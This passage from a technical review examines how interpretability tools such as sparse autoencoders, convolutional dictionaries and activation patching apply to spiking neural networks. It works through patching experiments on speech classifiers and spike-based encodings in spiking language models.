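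DUNL can also show how neurons differ. The kernels for 770 neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex fell into four groups. Neurons in three groups fired more in response to a puff of odour, with a different time course in each group, and neurons in the fourth fired less. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* used the method in a similar way, again with known odour times.

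#### What would change in a trained network

These results all come from biological recordings, and the team's other tests used simulated spikes with planted kernels. None used spikes from the hidden layer of a trained SNN. Those spikes have the same form, so DUNL should run on them, but three differences affect how well it would work.

The first is bin width. Tolooshams, Song and colleagues (2019) explain in *Convolutional dictionary learning based auto-encoders for natural exponential-family distributions* that this kind of model works best when the counts take many different values. An SNN neuron gives only 0 or 1 at each time step. In DUNL's simulations, small bins caused little trouble when event times were known but made events harder to find when their times were unknown. DUNL found about 80 per cent of events to within two bins when it had two kinds of event, 25 training trials and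 25-millisecond bins. Bins that wide would hide the order of two spikes three steps apart in a network with 2-millisecond steps. The jitter test described earlier can show how wide the bins can safely be. An analyst can also run an SNN on far more inputs than an animal can be shown, which should make smaller bins practical.

The second difference is that timing *between* neurons seems to matter most in speech networks. In the whisker experiment, all neurons had the same kernel, and a shared kernel can't represent "A, then B, then C". DUNL's equations also allow each neuron to have its own kernel while encouraging all neurons to share event times. For the three-neuron motif, A's kernel would peak at the start, B's two steps later and C's five steps later. That version would suit speech better, though it has many more parameters to learn.

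The third difference, which favours the SNN, is that in a simulated network it is easy to replace the neurons' spikes with a reconstruction and let the network continue from there. Tolooshams and colleagues couldn't do this with DUNL's reconstruction in a mouse's brain. They could check their dopamine features only by comparing them with reward size.

### SAEs with a sense of time

Several recent SAEs for language models drop the assumption that each moment is independent. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the features into two groups. An extra term in the training objective keeps the first group similar between nearby tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, and different between unrelated passages. The second group can change at every token. The first group captured meaning and context, while the second captured syntax.

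*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale, which the analyst can inspect. *Priors in Time* proposes Temporal Feature Analyzers, which split each vector into a part predictable from earlier vectors and a sparse part that is new.

The last idea is easy to adapt to membrane potentials because the predictable part, the leaked previous voltage minus any reset, is known. An analyst can subtract it exactly and train an SAE on the new input alone. This stops earlier spikes from reappearing as features at every later step, but it also removes any pattern spread over several steps.

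Steady features suit spikes less well, because the topic of a paragraph lasts for many tokens, whereas a coincidence between two neurons may last one step. Learned timescales look more promising, since an SNN may combine fast membranes with slowly changing thresholds, as in the memory network of Salaj and colleagues. But a timescale describes only how long a feature lasts, while a convolutional kernel also describes the order of events within it.

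Experiments on other sequence models show that SAEs can be useful without any of these changes. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on a transformer that predicts what a mouse is seeing from calcium recordings of its visual cortex. They treated each time step as an independent vector of 64 numbers and used 192 atoms. The best version reconstructed the vectors with an R² of 0.885. Substituting its reconstructions for the original vectors reduced the transformer's accuracy from about 45 per cent to just over 40, and removing the features tied to a variable impaired the transformer's predictions of that variable. *TimeSAE* reports an R² of 0.79 on a model that forecasts time series, and researchers have also trained SAEs on state-space models, which carry a hidden state forward much as an SNN does. Although Freeman and colleagues' data came from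 real neurons, their SAE worked on the transformer's continuous activity, so their results provide little evidence about how SAEs handle spikes.

### Two dictionaries for the same spikes

More than one dictionary may reconstruct the same activity well. Suppose neurons A and B sometimes fire alone and sometimes together. A dictionary with one atom for each neuron can rebuild every pattern, and so can one with a third atom for "A and B together". The sparsity penalty for the joint pattern is 2λ with the first dictionary and 1.41λ with the second, so training will probably add the third atom if there is room for it. Whether "A and B together" counts as a feature therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, regardless of whether the next layer detects the coincidence.

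Language models have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Individual features can change when the SAE is retrained, even if the set of directions they cover together stays much the same. Ba, who co-directed the DUNL project, also asks in *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) whether the components found by DUNL or an SAE are really the ground truth.

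Convolution adds another ambiguity, because moving a kernel one step later and all its events one step earlier leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Event times are therefore defined only relative to an arbitrary point in the kernel. Tolooshams and colleagues allow for such shifts when they score DUNL.

Simulations with DUNL also suggest a way to choose the dictionary's size. In data made from five kernels, the learned kernels were most consistent across repeated runs when DUNL was set to find five. When it was set to find more, some kernels became strongly correlated, a sign that they described the same event. An analyst could train several dictionaries on an SNN and keep only the features that recur. But a feature can recur because it is common in the data, so recurrence doesn't show that the network uses it.

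### Do neurons that rarely fire need a dictionary?

The case for SAEs rests on the idea that individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, challenges this with the finding that the neurons inside a transformer's feedforward blocks are as sparse a basis for describing the model's computation as SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that required finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons handled particular steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

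This suggests that an analyst should try interpreting the raw neurons of an SNN before training a dictionary, because each neuron has its own threshold and output signal, and most are already silent most of the time.

A neuron that rarely fires can still have several meanings. If exactly 3 of 128 neurons fire at a time, there are 341,376 possible combinations, and each neuron belongs to thousands of them. The sparseness may also result from competition between neurons. In *Unsupervised Visual Feature Learning with Spike-timing-dependent Plasticity* (2019), spiking networks had much sparser features than conventional autoencoders, mainly because active neurons suppressed their neighbours. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that building sparsity into a conventional network doesn't always make it easier to interpret.

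*Recognition of auditory objects from continuous and ultra-sparse spike streams* (2026) describes a system in which single neurons have clear meanings by design, since each learns to detect one acoustic feature. A syllable makes a group of these neurons fire in a characteristic order. Splitting the neurons into finer features would add little, but a convolutional dictionary could still help by grouping their spikes into syllables. In layers like this one, a dictionary is for finding patterns across time, whereas in a transformer it is mainly for separating features that share neurons.

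### An experiment that would settle more of this

SAEs should first be tested on a network whose features are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes the general argument that, without ground truth, nobody can tell whether an SAE has found real features or artefacts of reconstruction. A small SNN built by hand from pair detectors would provide that ground truth. The next step would be to test SAEs on the speech networks of Yu, Sun and Goodman, both those trained on ordinary recordings and those trained on recordings with equalised spike counts.

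For each hidden layer, the analyst would train SAEs on spike counts, single time steps, traces and membrane voltages, as well as a convolutional dictionary with a binomial likelihood. All would use the same average number of active features per recording. Tolooshams and Wu (2025) have published the DUNL data with a link to its code, so the convolutional dictionary could build on that code.

Three baselines are important:

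- The raw neurons, keeping only as many as the dictionary has active features.
- Dictionaries trained on the same spikes after shuffling their times, with each neuron's count unchanged.
- Dictionaries trained on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows why this is needed, since features can score well on such metrics even when the network has learned nothing.

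The substitution test that Sharkey and colleagues describe, in which the network runs on the reconstructed activity, should take priority over reconstruction error. For the convolutional dictionary, the analyst would draw spikes from the predicted probabilities, feed them to the next layer from the first step onwards, and average the results over several draws. Rounding the probabilities would be worse because it can remove spikes. If the dictionary spreads one spike over three steps, each with probability 0.3, rounding produces no spikes, while random draws produce 0.9 on average. If the intact network scores 70 per cent, silencing the layer gives 5 per cent and substituting the reconstruction gives 57 per cent, the dictionary has preserved 80 per cent of the layer's contribution to accuracy.

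To test for causal effects, the analyst would then change one feature at a time. Deleting the feature's events from the code would show whether the network needs it. Moving the events by five time steps, without changing their number or strength, would show whether their timing matters. The analyst would compare both results with the effects of making the same edits to randomly chosen features, matched for the number of spikes changed.

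The count-based SAE could do well even in a network that depends on the timing of its input, because an earlier layer may already have converted coincident spikes into spike counts. If it preserved as much accuracy as the convolutional dictionary, an ordinary SAE would be enough for the layer being analyzed.

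## Can circuits be traced through spikes and membrane state?

To show that a group of neurons or sparse autoencoder features forms a circuit, an analyst has to change the network's internal state during a run and observe the effect on the output. In a spiking network, that state includes each neuron's membrane potential, so an edit that changes a neuron's spikes but not its membrane potential can put the neuron in a state that no input could produce.

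### The unrolled graph

In the unrolled graph, it helps to split each neuron's copy at each time step into two nodes, a voltage U and a spike S. Four kinds of connection then join the nodes:

- a weight, from the sender's spike to the receiver's voltage
- the threshold, from U[t] to S[t]
- the leak, from U[t−1] to U[t], with strength β
- the reset, from S[t−1] to U[t], with strength −θ

In the pair detector from the first section (β = 0.9, θ = 1, input weight 0.6), input spikes at steps 1 and 2 make the neuron fire at step 2. The first input affects that output spike only through the leak connection from U[1] to U[2]. Cutting this connection lowers U[2] from 1.14 to 0.6 and the neuron doesn't fire, so the leak is part of the circuit.

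When one layer of 128 neurons feeds another for 500 steps, the unrolled graph contains 8.2 million copies of the 16,384 weights. The two layers' leaks and resets add only about 256,000 connections, but these carry all the neurons' memory. Kar and colleagues used a similar graph, without the leak, for their logical explanations.

The graph has far too many paths to test one by one. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons each and runs for 500 steps. The effect of an input spike at step 1 can stay in a first-layer neuron's voltage for any number of steps before a spike passes it on, and the same can happen in the second layer. Without counting the resets, this gives about 2 billion paths from one input spike to one output neuron's final voltage. Most of them are inactive in any given run, but the analyst doesn't know in advance which ones.

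### A spike without its reset

Suppose the pair detector receives input spikes at steps 1 and 3. Its voltage is 0.54 at step 2 and 1.09 at step 3, so it fires at step 3. In a second run, the inputs arrive at steps 1 and 2, and the neuron fires at step 2 with a voltage of 1.14. The analyst wants to patch the step-2 spike from the second run into the first. There are several ways to do it:

| Edit at step 2 | Voltage at step 3 | Output spikes | Possible in a real run? |
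|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.09 | step 3 | yes |
| insert the spike, without a reset | 1.09 | steps 2 and 3 | no |
| insert the spike and subtract the threshold | 0.09 | step 2 | no |
| set the voltage to 1.14 and let the spike and reset follow | 0.63 | step 2 | yes |

The first edit makes the neuron fire twice in a row, which it can't do on its own with this input. Its voltage can't exceed 1.5, so after a spike and reset it reaches at most 0.95 at the next step, which is too low to fire again. Any effect the analyst then sees in the next layer may come from this impossible pair of spikes.

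Subtracting the threshold gives the right spikes at first, but the wrong voltage. A neuron normally fires when its voltage is above 1, but this neuron's voltage was only 0.54, so the subtraction leaves it too low. If another input spike arrives at step 4, the neuron reaches 0.68 after the subtraction and does not fire, whereas with the patched voltage it reaches 1.16 and fires.

Removing a spike causes the opposite problem. If the analyst deletes the output spike at step 2 of the second run and cancels its reset, the voltage leaks only from 1.14 to 1.03. The neuron then fires at step 3 with no new input, so the edit has delayed the spike by one step instead of removing it. If the analyst keeps the reset, the neuron stays silent, but it has the voltage of a neuron that has just fired.

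To test what would have happened if the next layer had not received the spike, the analyst should keep that reset and edit only the outgoing connection, leaving the sending neuron unchanged. To test what would have happened if the neuron had not reached its threshold, the analyst should patch the voltage before the threshold comparison and let the software compute the spike and reset from it.

### Which part of the state to replace

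Transformer researchers similarly distinguish between replacing a component's output everywhere and replacing it on only one connection. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such test, including the size of the components, the replacement value, the positions in the text, and whether the edit destroys or restores the signal. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Small changes in method often changed the same circuit's score considerably. In an SNN, time steps take the place of text positions, and the analyst must also choose whether to edit spikes, voltages or both.

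The replacement value also has to be chosen carefully. Zero is a natural value for a spike, since most neurons are silent at most steps. Using the mean would make a neuron that fires at 7 per cent of steps send 0.07 of a spike at every step, which is not a natural value. Spikes taken from another run avoid this problem because they are always 0 or 1.

In a feedforward network, the analyst can avoid the clash between spikes and voltages by replacing a whole layer's spikes at every time step with those from one other run. The next layer then receives a spike sequence that the network produced in that run. The patched layer's voltages no longer matter, because they affect the rest of the network only through its spikes. If the layer has recurrent connections, its neurons also receive the patched spikes, so the analyst has to decide whether to update their voltages to match.

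A patch at a single step should instead copy the full state, including any synaptic currents, changing thresholds and spikes still travelling along delayed connections. It can test memory that spikes don't show. In the first section's example, two silent neurons had voltages of 0.67 and 0.44 at step 10, and the next input spike made only the first one fire. Copying the 0.67 into the second neuron at step 10 makes it fire on that input spike too. Copying the first neuron's output spikes up to step 10 would change nothing, because neither neuron had fired.

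### Moving one count by five milliseconds

The most detailed patching experiment on a trained SNN appears to be Dikmen's study of a speech classifier. The network has 3.3 million parameters and identifies 35 spoken commands with 86.08 per cent accuracy on the validation set. Its input is the number of spikes in each of 140 frequency features during each 5-millisecond interval. An input stage is followed by two blocks, each with an attention branch and a local branch. The attention branch can combine information from distant moments, while the local branch uses convolution over 31 time steps.

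Dikmen chose 100 recordings, two or three for each command, and made the smallest possible change in timing. Each changed input moved one count in one feature to the time step before or after, so the total number of spikes stayed the same. Dikmen ran the network on all 725,070 such inputs.

The label changed in 25,820 cases, or 3.6 per cent. Of these changes, 5,157 turned a correct answer into a wrong one, 9,031 corrected a mistake, and 11,632 replaced one wrong answer with another. The network had originally classified 84 of the 100 recordings correctly, and 13 of those had at least one change that made the answer wrong. Five recordings accounted for 93 per cent of the changes from a correct answer to a wrong one.

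In 88 per cent of the cases where the label stayed the same, the output of the second block still changed, usually by a large amount. Dikmen measured the change by dividing the length of the difference between the two activity vectors by the length of the original vector. The median was 0.65 when the label stayed the same and 0.70 when a correct answer became wrong.

An analyst therefore can't find a circuit just by looking for where activity changes. Among the inputs that changed the second block at all, the size of that change had a median correlation of only 0.05 with how much the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival changed. One 5-millisecond shift seems to alter activity widely, and most of those changes have little to do with the decision.

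### Putting the original activity back

For each of the 25,820 label changes, Dikmen reran the altered input, replaced the activity at one point in the network with activity from the original recording, and recomputed everything after that point. The replacement covered all neurons and time steps, and each run started with fresh voltages, so later layers built up their membrane potentials from a consistent sequence.

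Replacing the output of the input stage or of a whole block always restored the original answer. This had to happen, because everything downstream depends only on that output, so it served as a check on the method. Replacing the output of one branch was a real test:

| Replaced activity | Correct answers restored, each recording weighted equally (%) | 95% interval (%) | Restored, all harmful changes pooled (%) |
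|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, block 1 | 92.93 | 86.45–98.24 | 77.18 |
| Local, block 1 | 92.31 | 83.60–99.29 | 71.22 |
| Attention, block 2 | 91.26 | 83.56–97.82 | 77.64 |
| Local, block 2 | 78.51 | 61.79–92.76 | 41.17 |

The pooled figures are lower because a few recordings with very many harmful changes were harder to restore. The first column weights the 13 vulnerable recordings equally, but its intervals are wide because there are so few recordings. The local branch of the second block looks least effective, but no difference between attention and local branches remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

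When a change in timing had corrected a mistake, restoring the original activity usually brought the mistake back. An analyst should therefore say whether a patch aims to recover the network's original answer or the correct one.

### Why a restored answer does not identify a circuit

These patches show that the original activity in a branch is often sufficient to restore the decision. They don't show that it is necessary, since patching any of several branches usually works. A likely reason is that most of the vulnerable recordings were near-ties. Twelve of the 13 were among the quarter of correct recordings with the smallest lead over the runner-up, so undoing part of the disturbance anywhere may be enough to restore the decision.

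Dikmen's patches also replace a branch's whole output at once, which is up to about 51,000 values (256 channels over up to 200 time steps). The important activity might be confined to ten neurons during 30 milliseconds or spread over the whole recording. To find out, an analyst would have to patch smaller groups of channels and shorter stretches of time, and also run the test in reverse by putting the disturbed activity into the original run. A small patch that restores the answer in one direction and destroys it in the other is a much better candidate for a circuit.

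A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour isn't necessarily unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained conventional networks small enough that every possible circuit could be listed. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations. An unrolled SNN has many more nodes, so it probably has more alternatives.

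An intervention can also disturb more than its target. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch brain. Suddenly silencing it stops the bird from singing properly, while permanent damage causes only a temporary loss, apparently because the sudden silence disrupts other regions. In transformers, later components partly compensate for a removed attention head. A spiking neuron can compensate by itself, as the pair detector did when the analyst deleted its spike and it fired one step later.

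Hu and colleagues recommend specifying exactly what operation a component is supposed to perform, then testing a prediction that rival accounts don't share. The pair detector, for example, might count two spikes, or it might detect two spikes no more than three steps apart. Deleting either input silences the neuron, which fits both accounts. Moving the second input from three steps after the first to four also silences it, which fits only the second account. In SNNs, moving spikes is therefore a useful addition to deleting them.

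### Spike changes that cannot reach the answer

An analyst can sometimes use the readout to rule out part of the graph without patching. Dikmen examined two further speech networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Their last hidden layer has 320 recurrent neurons. The readout computes the class scores from each neuron's total spike count and its counts in four consecutive 250-millisecond windows.

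If a neuron in the last layer fires at 40 milliseconds in one run and at 60 in another, and no other spike in that layer differs, all the spike counts are the same. The class scores must then be the same too, whatever the readout weights are. Across 1,297,705 small timing changes, 89,176 altered the last layer's spikes without changing any count in one network, and 72,380 did so in the other. Another 8,117 and 5,373 changes, respectively, altered spikes in earlier layers, but their effects did not reach the last layer.

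For the connections into the readout, the analyst can therefore merge all the time steps in each window, which reduces 32,000 spike nodes (320 neurons at 100 steps each) to 1,280 counts. This doesn't apply to connections within the last layer. Those neurons are recurrent, so moving one spike can change which other neurons fire later, which may change a count.

The two networks also show why a circuit found in one trained copy needs checking in another. Their accuracies were 72.3 and 72.5 per cent, but small timing changes altered the second network's answer 5.2 times as often as the first's. Four recordings that only the second network had originally classified correctly accounted for all of this difference.

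### Can gradients choose what to patch?

Patching needs a separate run for every component, so Cirillo and colleagues describe attribution patching as a faster approximation. It multiplies the planned change in a component's activity by the gradient of the output with respect to that activity, so one backward pass gives an estimate for every component. In an SNN, a spike changes by a full unit, and the gradient has to be a surrogate.

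Dikmen's search for harmful timing changes is a good test of this type of estimate, though it changes the input instead of a hidden layer. Moving a count from one step to the next subtracts one at the old step and adds one at the new step, so the estimated effect is the gradient at the new step minus the gradient at the old one. Dikmen ranked every possible move by how much it should help the runner-up class overtake the predicted one, and checked the ranking against the complete results.

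With a budget of 100 moves per recording, the ranking found 7 of the 13 vulnerable recordings, while random choice would find 7.6 on average. With 1,000 moves, the ranking found 11 and random choice would find 10.3. Using gradients for all 34 rival classes instead of one raised the ranking's result at 100 moves from 7 to 8 at best.

The first harmful move ranked 4,509th in one recording and 5,612th in another. Finding all 13 vulnerable recordings this way meant testing 73 per cent of all possible moves. These two recordings had only one or two harmful moves among thousands, so they would be difficult for any method. Dikmen also used fixed rankings from one type of surrogate, and a search that recalculated the gradient after each move might do better.

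Attribution patching may be more accurate in late hidden layers, because the gradient passes back through fewer spikes. Nobody seems to have tested this on a trained SNN. Without also patching a random sample of low-ranked components, an analyst can't tell how many important ones the gradient missed.

### When a membrane links two recordings

The graph an analyst draws may not match the code that runs. The software for Dikmen's main network processes up to 256 recordings at once, and these should not affect one another. But in two of the attention stages, the code put the values in the wrong order before passing them to leaky neurons. It therefore processed values from 200 different recordings as 200 time steps of one neuron's input, and the leak carried voltage from one recording into the next.

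Reversing the order of the recordings changed 531 of 9,981 answers but lowered accuracy only from 86.33 to 85.86 per cent. When Dikmen separated the recordings at those two stages, every score was identical in both orders. The recordings had mixed because a leaky neuron combines whatever the code presents as consecutive steps. An activation function such as ReLU would not have mixed them at this point, because it handles each value separately.

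Dikmen avoided the problem in the patching experiments by running one recording at a time. The same precaution makes sense for other work on SNNs, as does checking that the order of the inputs has no effect. Patching in a mixed batch could appear to reveal a circuit that depends on an unrelated recording.

Copying activity between recordings of different lengths is also difficult, because the analyst may have to add silent steps to the shorter one. Adding such steps changed 3.45 per cent of this network's answers even when it processed the recordings separately. Dikmen didn't need to add steps, because the original and altered versions of each recording had the same length.

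### Neurons that fire together

Instead of testing thousands of neurons separately, one can look for groups that act together. *Rare Events, Real Signals* does this for the spiking image network described earlier. It groups each neuron with those in the previous layer whose spikes coincide with its own more often than expected by chance.

The measure is the spike time tiling coefficient. For neurons A and B, it is

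STTC = ½ [ (P_A − T_B) / (1 − P_A T_B) + (P_B − T_A) / (1 − P_B T_A) ]

P_A is the share of A's spikes that coincide with a spike from B, and T_B is the share of time steps at which B fires. P_B and T_A are the same with the neurons swapped. The measure is 0 when the spikes coincide as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always coincide. Its general form allows a small window around each spike, but here only spikes at the same time step count as coinciding.

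The 10,000 test images, at four steps each, give 40,000 time steps. Suppose A and B each fire 800 times and coincide 80 times. Then P_A is 0.1 and T_B is 0.02, so the coefficient is about 0.08. To test whether this could be chance, the method shifts the spike trains by random amounts 150 times, wrapping spikes that pass the end back to the start, and recalculates the coefficient each time. B joins A's group if the real coefficient is more than four standard deviations above the average of the shifted ones.

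In this example, chance would give about 16 coincidences, with a standard deviation of about 4. About 33 coincidences would be enough for membership, which corresponds to a coefficient of only about 0.02. With so much data, very weak relationships count as significant.

#### A threshold on the number of active members

The study then plots how often a neuron fires against how many members of its group are firing. For many neurons the curve looks like a ReLU, staying near zero while few members are active and rising steadily once enough fire together. On average, the rise starts when about 16 per cent of the group is active, a level reached in roughly 8 per cent of cases. Neurons with larger groups have shallower curves. The cases with many active members are also the ones that carry reliable information about the class.

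This is a simple description of what drives a neuron, but part of the pattern follows from the method. The study selected group members that tend to fire when the neuron fires, so the neuron's firing rate should rise with the number of active members. The curves were stable across four batches of images, and groups of uncorrelated neurons did not show the same response. However, the study selected the members using the full test set, which included all four batches.

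The description also doesn't fit every neuron. In its check across batches, the study excluded neurons that a ReLU fitted poorly, which removed 11 in the last pair of layers examined but 5,946 in the middle pair, well over half of those sampled.

#### What the groups leave open

A group isn't a circuit, because its members don't have to be connected to the neuron. Two neurons may fire together because both respond to fur, even though neither affects the other. The study separates members that connect directly to the neuron from those that don't, and in the last pair of layers the two kinds were about equally common.

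As described earlier, randomly rearranging the trained weights within each layer eliminated the ReLU-like response. This suggests that the response depends on the learned weights, not just the network's architecture. But the rearrangement also reduced the share of active neurons from about 90 per cent to below 40 per cent in one of the layers examined and below 10 per cent in another. The response may therefore have disappeared partly because there were fewer spikes. A better control would adjust the thresholds until the rearranged network fired at the trained network's rate.

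The study leaves a causal test for later. An analyst could run it by taking an image that makes many members fire and blocking their spikes on the connections to the neuron, then blocking the same number of spikes from connected neurons outside the group as a baseline. A second test could address the finding that knowing *which* members fired adds little to knowing how many. The analyst would turn off one connected member and turn on another, keeping the number the same. If the neuron's response often changed, the count would predict the response well but explain poorly how the neuron works.

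### The geometry of recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the most useful unit may be the combined activity of all the neurons rather than a group of them. Neuroscientists often describe the activity of N neurons as a point moving through a space with N dimensions, one for each neuron's firing rate. If the point stays close to a line or a plane, one or two numbers are enough to describe the whole network's activity.

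Some connection patterns guarantee this in networks of continuous units. In the simplest case, the weight from neuron j to neuron i is

P_ij = m_i n_j / N

The n values determine how much each neuron contributes to a shared total, and the m values determine how strongly that total feeds back to each neuron. A matrix of this form has rank one. If neuron i also receives an outside signal with weight I_i, its activation is

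x_i(t) = κ(t) m_i + v(t) I_i

where κ is the strength of the recurrent activity and v is the strength of the signal. These two numbers describe the activation of every neuron.

Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic (2023), in *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure*, tested whether this also works for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They simulated 12,500 neurons whose connections were mostly random, with a weak rank-one pattern added. When they smoothed the spikes with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the activity moved mainly in the predicted plane. With 1 millisecond, it spread over many dimensions, and changes in the average firing rate of the whole network dominated. The transition between the two occurred at around 10 milliseconds.

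This helps when a network uses a rate code, because findings about conventional recurrent networks may carry over. It helps less with speech networks that depend on timing between neurons, because smoothing over 100 milliseconds would hide much of that timing. The jitter test described earlier can show how much smoothing is safe.

Cimeša and colleagues also found activity that averages would miss. Some networks had two stable patterns with the same overall firing rate, and in others the neurons oscillated out of phase, so their average hardly changed. They built these networks from the equations instead of training them on a task, so a trained network may not have such a tidy structure.

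Two related papers interpret the membrane threshold geometrically. *Approximating nonlinear functions with latent boundaries in low-rank excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (2023) shows that the thresholds of a rank-one population together form a boundary whose position determines the network's output. *Storing overlapping associative memories on latent manifolds in low-rank spiking networks* (2024) splits the recurrent weights into a part that sets the surface on which activity can move and a part that sets how it moves along that surface.

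Geometry also suggests a way to patch voltages. If a network has two stable patterns along the direction m, the analyst could add a small multiple of m to all the voltages at once. If this switches the network from one pattern to the other, and an equally large push in a random direction doesn't, the direction has a causal role. This patch suits voltages better than spikes because a voltage can change by a fraction, while a spike either occurs or doesn't.

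Patching single neurons can miss computation that a population performs as a whole. *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* describes spiking networks in which fast, strong connections make the neurons' timing errors cancel, so the population's activity and the output stay stable even though individual spike times vary widely from trial to trial. Moving one neuron's spikes in such a network might have no effect on the output.

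#### A connection pattern that training produces

Fewer studies examine networks trained to do a task. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* trains one network on several tasks from cognitive neuroscience, then studies its population activity and the roles of individual neurons. *Task success in trained spiking neural network models* (Zhu, Smith and colleagues, 2026) looks at the connections between neurons.

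Zhu and colleagues used networks of 240 excitatory and 60 inhibitory neurons with sparse recurrent connections. The task was to report at every millisecond whether 15 or 100 per cent of the dots in a display were moving in the same direction. The researchers sorted the neurons by which of these two conditions made them fire more.

Before training, inhibitory connections were equally strong within and between the two groups. Afterwards, they were about twice as strong between neurons that preferred opposite states. Excitatory connections instead became stronger between neurons with the same preference. In this "push-pull" arrangement, neurons that prefer one state support each other and suppress neurons that prefer the other. The arrangement did not appear in networks trained only to reach a target firing rate.

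Networks without connections between excitatory neurons did worse on the task and didn't develop the pattern, which fits the idea that the pattern helps. But removing those connections changes the network in many other ways. A more direct test would weaken only the inhibition between opposite groups in a trained network and compare the effect with that of weakening the same number of other inhibitory connections.

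The networks' performance was also modest. Their mean squared error against targets of 0 or 1 averaged 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant output of 0.5 would score. The pattern clearly results from training on the task, but it is less clear that it is a good solution.

Zhu and colleagues also shifted each recurrent spike by a random amount of up to 5 milliseconds and passed the shifted spikes through the trained output weights. The error rose from 0.28 to 0.4, although the spike counts stayed the same. This is the hidden-layer timing test suggested earlier, and it shows that this network's output depends on precise timing. The edit changes only the spikes sent to the output, so the recurrent neurons' voltages don't need to match the shifted spikes.

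### Reading and writing voltages on a chip

All of these experiments ran in simulation, where the analyst can pause the network and change any number in it. Patching a voltage on a neuromorphic chip requires access that isn't needed for normal use. Digital chips such as Loihi store each membrane potential as a number in memory, so in principle software can read it and write a new value between time steps. An analogue chip holds the voltage as electric charge, so the analyst needs circuits that can measure and set the charge on a chosen neuron.

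Sending every voltage off the chip would also use up some of the energy that sparse firing saves, because a layer has a voltage for every neuron at every step but far fewer spikes.

If only the spikes are available, the analyst can run a copy of the network in a simulator and patch the copy. It has to use the chip's rounding, reset rule and order of operations, because a tiny difference in voltage near the threshold can add or remove a spike. Dikmen found that even a CPU and a GPU gave different answers to 2 of 9,981 recordings, and to 26 of the 25,820 altered inputs that had changed the label. Before trusting a patch made in the simulator, the analyst should check that the copy reproduces the chip's spikes step by step on the unpatched inputs.

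## Are spiking language models easier to interpret with transformer tools?

Most spiking language models are transformers with some parts replaced, so they seem natural candidates for transformer tools. How well the tools work depends on what the spikes do. In some models, the spikes only transmit a number that an ordinary calculation has produced for each token (a piece of text). An analyst can convert the spikes back into that number and continue as with a transformer. In other models, neurons add up spikes over several time steps, leak some of the total at each step, and reset after firing, so the timing of the spikes can change the result.

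### Spikes that spell out a number

SpikingBrain uses spikes only to pass numbers on. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open transformer, replaced its attention with cheaper versions and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. The model converts activations into spikes just before it multiplies them by a weight matrix. It first sets a threshold from the average size of the activations x:

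V_th = mean(|x|) / k

where a larger k gives more spikes. It then divides each activation by the threshold and rounds to an integer. With k = 2, the activations 2.4, −0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 have a threshold of 0.5 and become 5, −2, 1 and 1.

Pan and colleagues describe three ways to write such an integer as spikes. A binary code sends one spike per unit, so it can't represent −2. A ternary code also allows negative spikes. A bitwise code uses one time step per binary digit:

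| Integer | Step 1 (worth 1) | Step 2 (worth 2) | Step 3 (worth 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer multiplies each step's spikes by the weights, scales the result by the value assigned to that step, and adds the scaled results together. This gives exactly the same answer as multiplying the integers by the weights.

To use a transformer tool here, the analyst adds up the digits and multiplies by the threshold, which gives 2.5, −1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. These values differ from the original activations only by rounding. The analyst needs the threshold because doubling every activation also doubles the threshold but leaves the integers unchanged. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the integers alone would not capture that change in strength.

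Tools designed for spike trains can mislead when spikes encode the binary digits of an activation. The integer 7 takes three spikes and 8 takes only one, so spike counts don't track the size of the activation. Moving the last spike of 5 one step later turns it into 9. A jitter test would therefore show extreme sensitivity to timing, but only because moving the spikes changes the encoded number.

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) works in much the same way as its predecessor. The team converted Qwen3-4B and wrote each 8-bit activation as seven signed steps, with a separate threshold for each group of 128 activations. This lowered accuracy by 0.69 per cent. They also built a version without spikes for ordinary graphics chips. In both generations, the attention calculation and the memory it builds up use ordinary numbers.

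In *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a network with integer activations, then unfold each integer into spikes of 0 or 1 when the network runs. Adding up the spikes and a learned constant recovers the integer. Their neuron has a leak, but by default it uses a single integer step, unfolded into four spike steps, so there is no earlier integer step for the leak to act on.

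### Spike times that stand for numbers

A model can also encode a number in the time of a single spike. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) builds versions of GPT-2 and BERT this way, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. A neuron's value is a reference time minus its spike time. If the reference is 500, a spike at 480 means 20 and a spike at 530 means −30.

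In this model, an earlier spike drives the next neuron's voltage for longer, so a spike's effect depends on both its timing and the connection's weight. Zhao and colleagues show that the result still equals that of an ordinary linear layer, provided no value falls outside the time window. An analyst can therefore convert spike times into activations, as in Mostafa's single-spike network.

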